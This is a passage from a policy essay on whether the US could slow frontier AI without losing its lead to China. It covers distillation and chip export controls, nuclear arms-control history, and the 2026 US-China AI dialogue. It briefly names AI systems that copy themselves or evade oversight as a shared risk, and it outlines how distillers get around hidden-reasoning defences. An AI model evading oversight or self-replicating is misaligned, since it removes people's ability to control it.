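The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It puts the raw lead at 4–8 months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Even so, it concludes that a slowdown within the US alone can gain at most a year or so, the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment.

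### Where the estimates could go wrong

To try to stop the copying, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% drop in the data that distillers collect. The measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

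Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some resellers also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also matters less in coding, the skill most likely to help AI build its own successor, because the model's actions stay visible and anyone can check the result by running it.

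If the defences do work, Chinese labs will copy less and fall further behind, but an American slowdown will then do less to hold them back. If copying stopped completely, for example, the lead might grow to 13 months, with Chinese labs keeping their usual speed whatever the US did. A six-month halt would then leave a lead of seven months, compared with four in the half-speed example. A 12-month halt would leave one month in both. The defences therefore make a short halt safer, but in a halt of more than about a year, the date China catches up would depend on its own compute.

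China is a long way behind in making its own AI chips. Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories made the memory in only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year, according to 80,000 Hours. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of high-speed memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

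Qian thinks China's often-cited advantages in electricity, talent and data would matter little during a slowdown. Plentiful power helps to run inefficient chips but doesn't supply advanced ones. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Companies now make more of their gains after the initial training on internet text. This later work needs specialised data, and China's industry for supplying it is at an early stage.

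China could still do better than the national totals suggest by pooling its companies' chips in one project, which is one of the objections Parrack lists to his argument. The American advantage is 9 to 1 nationally but 3.5 to 1 between individual labs, so a pooled Chinese project might match or pass any single American company.

Theft is a bigger problem for estimates of the lead than chips are. A country that steals a model's weights gets the model without training it, and Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. The risk of theft also weakens the objection to pausing, because racing ahead with poor security could let China steal the most dangerous models soon after American companies finish them. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the US with a larger lead at superhuman levels. The effect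 of a pause on the lead therefore depends on what companies do during it.

Even if Chinese labs caught up, they might struggle to keep up their pace with nobody to follow. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reason, which was that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but it would be hard to surpass it that way. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would remain a follower unless it learned to do original work as well as imitate.

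But both men were explaining why their companies should change. DeepSeek has already invented ways to make models more efficient, and American labs have adopted Chinese techniques. A long American halt would give Chinese labs a strong reason to do more of their own frontier research. The new defences against distillation may have the same effect, and the Hindustan Times suggests that American labs may come to regret cutting off their rivals.

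The US could also restart before China passed it. The AI Futures Project relies on this option, saying the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting and later resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, though he is more open to pacing. To restart in time, the US would need to know how good China's unreleased models are. According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese labs seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly, which would make them harder to assess.

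### Export controls

The US has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China for several years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that these controls slow China's AI industry as a whole more than they slow any single training run. China can still gather enough chips for one impressive model but has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers, so a good Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

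US export controls on AI chips have had large gaps. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and says renting chips in data centres abroad is the biggest channel. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted these rentals. Companies now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese firms access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

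ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use for frontier training. In its model, every ten percentage points of this rented compute blocked by the remote-access rule would delay China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month gain would require blocking about half of it. ChinaTalk doubts that the rule will be enforced well enough to do this. The rule exempts chips that companies use only for recommending content, and smugglers already have channels through intermediaries.

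Six months of compute is also worth less than six months of capability. If Chinese labs lost a third of all their compute, the American advantage would grow from 16 to 24 times, which at IFP's rate equals a little under two months of capability. Some effects have already appeared, though. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases.

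Anyone who opposes slowing down because the US could lose its lead should also want to stop American chips from reaching China, so support for export controls is a useful test of whether that fear is sincere. Anthropic supports the controls, which is consistent with its stated fear. Sacks said every month counted, but 80,000 Hours notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using competition with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones.

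Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that democracies have room to slow down. Anthropic claims in a paper that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12–24 months. That would be enough time for the year or two of alignment work Amodei describes, if companies used the lead for it. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown indefinitely. Builders who cite the lead as their reason not to slow down should be able to say how long a lead would change their minds.

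A longer lead also makes it harder to persuade China to join a pause. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would be negotiating about pace with a country that is trying to keep it behind. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes commentators who describe American talk of slowing down as a way to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, expects every company to continue at full speed while urging its rivals to hold back. The export controls that let the US pause alone for longer without losing its lead also help convince people like Ma that an American offer of a joint pause would be a trick.

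## Whether rival governments would agree and keep to it: past treaties and the US-China talks

In 1946 Soviet officials rejected an American offer to share control of atomic energy, which they saw as a way to keep the US ahead. Ma Jihua sees American talk of slowing down AI in much the same way. Over the half-century after 1946, the US and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear tests and missiles, and mostly kept them. No government has publicly offered another a pause in AI, so the nuclear record is the main evidence on whether rivals would sign a pact (*a*) and whether it would then hold (*h*).

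### Limits on weapons, 1946 to 2026

The US and the Soviet Union, later Russia, were the main parties to all of these attempts:

| Agreement | What it covered | How each side checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would have owned or inspected it | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own detectors | Still in force |
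| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All germ weapons | No inspections | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | 1988–2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspectors, satellites and data exchanges | 1994–2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year | 2011–2026 |

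Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US at the United Nations, presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, and no country could veto penalties for violations. The US, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs before controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the plan came to a vote in December, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

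The dispute was largely about who would go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to stop their bomb programme and let inspectors in while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm without any way to check whether Moscow was building bombs. An AI pact would raise the same dispute if one side had to stop, or open its labs, while the other kept an advantage.

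The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The US and Soviet governments had both wanted to ban every test, but Moscow would accept only three inspections a year on its territory and Washington wanted seven. In July 1963 they agreed in under two weeks to ban all but underground tests. Neither side had to admit inspectors, because planes and ground stations could detect fallout. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, though. Both countries tested more bombs after 1963 than before, now underground. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

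The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but a country that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American programme unilaterally in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use in it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then built a huge secret programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

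Biopreparat should lower anyone's confidence in whistleblowers, since it employed tens of thousands of people and kept its secret for about 15 years. If just 1,000 people had each had an independent 1% chance of talking, the odds against all of them keeping quiet would have been more than 20,000 to one. But Biopreparat's staff weren't deciding independently, since they lived in a police state that rarely let them travel, and many probably didn't know what their work was for.

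Inspections were crucial to the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and could return at short notice for 13 years, and each country posted monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. Soviet leaders had refused such inspections for four decades, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any site at short notice, but they dropped the demand once Moscow seemed likely to agree, because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in secret American sites. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty, complaining also that it left China free to build such missiles.

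New START broke down more slowly. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to replace it to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's nuclear build-up. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, say the world has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. They cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, roughly the number New START allowed each side to deploy. In their view, a two-country treaty stopped making sense once a third country could match its limits. A US-China pact on AI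 would face the same problem if another country, or a company outside both, got close to the frontier.

### What the lasting treaties had in common

Governments kept arms limits best where each could see what the other was doing. Missile silos show up on satellite photographs and bomb tests scatter fallout, while a germ weapon can begin in a building that looks like a vaccine plant. A large data centre is about as visible as a missile base, but research on better algorithms is as hard to detect as research on anthrax. The missile treaties are therefore a fair precedent for a cap on large training runs, but the germ weapons treaty is a closer precedent for the research ban that a pause of several decades would also need.

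Arms control has not always required rough parity. The US had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The INF Treaty and both START treaties set equal ceilings, such as zero missiles or 1,550 warheads for each side, so neither country promised to stay behind. The 1946 Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to stop developing nuclear weapons while only the US had them. The Soviets were then about four years behind, while the most cited estimate of China's lag in AI is seven months. By that measure the two AI powers are much closer to parity than the nuclear powers were in 1946, although a few months may matter more in AI, where models change so quickly.

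President Trump thinks the US lead over China is larger. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September he put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and concluded that the US shouldn't open up its AI to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up," he said. A leader who thinks this way would have to become less confident or more frightened before he signed anything like New START.

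Fear led the superpowers to negotiate in 1963, and American and Chinese officials already share a fear of accidents between their armed forces. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring, during the American operation against Iran. Officials say much less about a company losing control of its own model, the danger that most worries pause advocates, although Xi Jinping often speaks of keeping AI under human control. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

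It also helped that the signatories gave up so little. After the test ban they could still test underground, and after the INF Treaty they still had thousands of missiles of other ranges. Nixon renounced weapons his generals didn't much want. But a halt to frontier AI would stop the US and China from advancing the technology they most want to lead in.

### Two readings of the record

Optimists about a pause can point out that countries with thousands of warheads aimed at each other still admitted each other's inspectors. Each of the three missile treaties ran for at least 15 years, far longer than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. The Soviet Union went from refusing all serious inspection to accepting monitors at a missile factory, so a government's refusal in one decade is weak evidence of what it will refuse in the next.

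On the gloomier reading, no treaty has ever stopped a technology as profitable as AI. The nearest case is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies made good money from those chemicals, but they could sell substitutes instead. AI companies could similarly keep selling their existing models during a pause, but their investors are paying for the models that come next. Trump told a reporter that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for the Epoch Times.

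The treaties in the table are also a favorable sample. They are mostly agreements that governments wanted enough to sign, so they are better evidence about *h* than about *a*. Even their implications for *h* depend on how long a pause has to last. All of them lasted longer than a two-year slowdown would need to. A pause of several decades would have to outlast all the missile treaties except, perhaps, the INF Treaty, which Russia was probably already breaking by the end.

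Negotiations were also slow. Test ban talks began in 1958 and took five years, and talks on intermediate-range missiles took six. Perry World House argues that people overstate the problem of fast-moving technology, since a limit on military AI only has to keep up with the armed forces, which adopt new tools slowly. That is a good answer for military uses, but it doesn't help with a company that trains a dangerous model before any army has adopted it.

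### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the month of Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing AI again. He told CNBC he didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The US would write its own best practices and values into the rules, he said, and then "roll those out to the world". Anthropic also expects talks to go best when America has a big lead. But in 1946, when only the US had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused.

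On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about his essay. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for everyone to promote its "open and inclusive development", according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. He didn't mention the speed of development. Amodei's essay had asked for limits on chip sales to China as well as a slowdown, and the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), treats Guo's answer as a reply to the proposed chip limits. Global Times was blunter and called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". China's minister of state security,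 by contrast, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but uses "AI" rather than "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither side said when the channel would open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they also left open which incidents would justify using it and what each would have to reveal.

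Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterward he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Chinese account of the meeting includes a promise to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, but nothing about the speed of AI development.

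Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against "illusions" about their differences. Neither the exchange nor the alerts would slow AI development. But if both countries came to test models the same way, they would have a common measure of danger, which any later agreement about capability would need.

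Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in every military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that "we must stay ahead".

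Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes." He also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. One could read the first remarks as a small move toward limits, but neither government has published any draft regulations.

### Why a hotline doesn't limit anything

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals talk and be more open with each other so that neither starts a war by mistake. A limit, by contrast, forbids something, and a serious one lets each side check that the other is complying. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the break-in wasn't an attack. That might prevent a crisis, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI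 from training a more capable model.

The United States and the Soviet Union improved their communication while continuing to build up their weapons. In 1963 they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the Americans used to avoid misunderstandings during the 1967 and 1973 wars between Israel and its neighbours. Yet both arsenals contained far more powerful long-range missiles at the end of the 1970s than at the start. Governments can also easily abandon communication measures like these. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had agreed to provide under the Vienna Document, a European accord.

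The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to a limit because it rules out a way of using AI. But TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which military actions count as major and how much a human must do, since an officer who approves a machine's plan in four seconds is arguably involved. Even if both armies followed the rule, their governments could still train a superintelligence.

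Confidence-building can still make a later limit easier. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals to exchange warnings, and they later used the centers to send the notifications that the INF and START treaties required. The new AI channel could likewise carry the notifications a pause would need, and a frank report of a serious accident might also frighten the other government into wanting a pause. But War on the Rocks warns that the talks can become an end in themselves, and a few years of discussing testing could let both governments avoid acting on the pace of development.

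### Proposals for getting China to agree

Salib and Goldstein (2026) predict in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They argue that the US should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. This presumably means cutting off something Chinese AI companies need, most likely advanced chips.

Suppose, to illustrate how the threat could work with invented numbers, that China values racing at 6 if it can get American chips and at 3 if it can't. It assigns 2 to a pact that freezes the American lead and 5 to a pact with the same ceiling for both countries. Without the threat, China would race. Under the threat, racing is worth only 3, so China would still reject the freeze but would accept the equal ceiling. The threat works only if signing removes it. If China expects the US to withhold chips either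 way, the equal pact is worth less to it, perhaps less than 3.

A pact that froze every lab at its current level would keep China second, and one that made every lab cut its research by the same proportion would do roughly the same. A common ceiling, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty, would set the same limit for both countries, as the missile treaties did. American builders who say they want a pact but also want to keep the lead are asking for the version that Salib expects China to refuse.

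A rising power has accepted an inferior position before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five the US or Britain had. It couldn't have won a building race against the US, and in return the Americans and British promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew how little it would settle for. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. Pressure and a concession had produced a pact that lasted about 14 years, until Japan thought it could do better without it. That supports Salib's emphasis on "permanently", though Beijing might accept second place for two years.

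In 2026 the US put pressure on China over chips, but nobody is reported to have offered chips in exchange for a slower pace, so the year's events don't test the proposal. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's ministries objected, but the presidents still met and signaled closeness, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After the summit, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The proposal may only work for a limited time. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind, but the threat of withholding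 chips weakens as they catch up.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describing Beijing's perspective, asks what cooperation on safety would consist of if the US wants it while restricting China's access to the chips that frontier AI needs. One answer would be a pact that let China buy more chips under inspection, but this would give up some of the advantage that Amodei thinks gives democracies room to slow down.

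Others blame tone. Falcucci's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei labelled it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat, though he concedes that it didn't study leaders. Events since then don't support a claim that strong. Guo and Global Times did complain, but within two weeks Xi had agreed to the dialogue and the channel. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, although he had softened his language by then. Governments seem able to ignore an insult, particularly one from a company executive, if they want the deal.

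Falcucci's positive suggestion, to talk about what both sides stand to lose, fits the evidence better. Everything the two presidents have agreed about AI so far, from nuclear decisions to incidents, concerns such shared risks. Bill Bishop proposes building on this in his newsletter Sinocism. In a plan he drafted with OpenAI's Astra model, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead quarterly meetings that included the Chinese military and security services as well as civilian regulators. The dialogue would cover risks such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered pathogens, but would not address competition over AI. Bishop is sceptical that even this can happen, given the politics. If he is right, an agreement on pacing AI development is not possible for now.

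Wagman thinks the two countries could accept her warning signs and brakes without settling broader questions such as privacy or military use, on which she thinks they are unlikely to agree soon. Neither benefits from losing control of a system that copies itself or evades oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, where she worked, offers some support for her view. It has no treaty and no police, yet its members, including the US and China, review each other's controls on money laundering. Countries that do badly can end up on a public list that makes banks wary of them. But being listed hurts a country because it threatens its access to the international financial system, and it's hard to imagine such a body making a similar threat against the US or China.

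If her approach is right, governments that don't trust each other can still agree on warning signs in advance. They haven't yet done so, and they haven't even agreed on what counts as an incident for their incident channel. Such a definition would start with an exchange of testing methods. If the coming meetings produce a shared list of dangerous capabilities, that will support her view, and a list that commits anyone to stop would support it much more strongly.

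### Has not agreed, or would not agree

The United States has never offered China a pause, so China has not turned one down, though builders sometimes cite its attitude as if it had. The clearest refusal on record in 2026 came from the US president, who said that his country would not be putting on brakes. There is good evidence that the two countries won't sign a pause in the next year or two, but at least as much of it comes from Washington as from Beijing.

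It is much harder to judge how Beijing would respond to a serious offer. On 14 September, Guo could easily have said that China would slow down if the US did, which would have committed China to nothing while Trump was refusing. That he didn't is modest evidence of unwillingness. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI is central to it. Chinese labs also learn a great deal from American ones, so officials may not want to stop a race in which following is easy.

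On the other side, Xi has raised human control of AI at both of the autumn summits, and his government agreed to every form of contact that Washington publicly proposed. Because China is behind the US in AI, it would also gain from a limit that stopped the US from advancing, unless it expected the US to cheat. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the midterm elections hadn't changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials should now turn the presidents' understandings into practice. His optimism about the general relationship isn't evidence about AI limits, and none of the Chinese scholars quoted after Shenzhen said whether Beijing would accept one.

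American politics could shift as well. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November that the priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. One representative's support is far short of the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs, but a different president could make an offer that Trump won't.

A useful offer would have to be specific enough for Beijing to accept or refuse. It would name a common ceiling or agreed warning signs, which inspectors could enter which American labs, and which chip restrictions would end if China complied. Builders and advocates would learn far more from Beijing's reply to that offer than from its reaction to an essay by the head of an American company. The United States would also have to be prepared to carry out its own offer. In 1987 the Soviets were willing to accept inspections anywhere, and the Americans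 turned out not to be ready for them.
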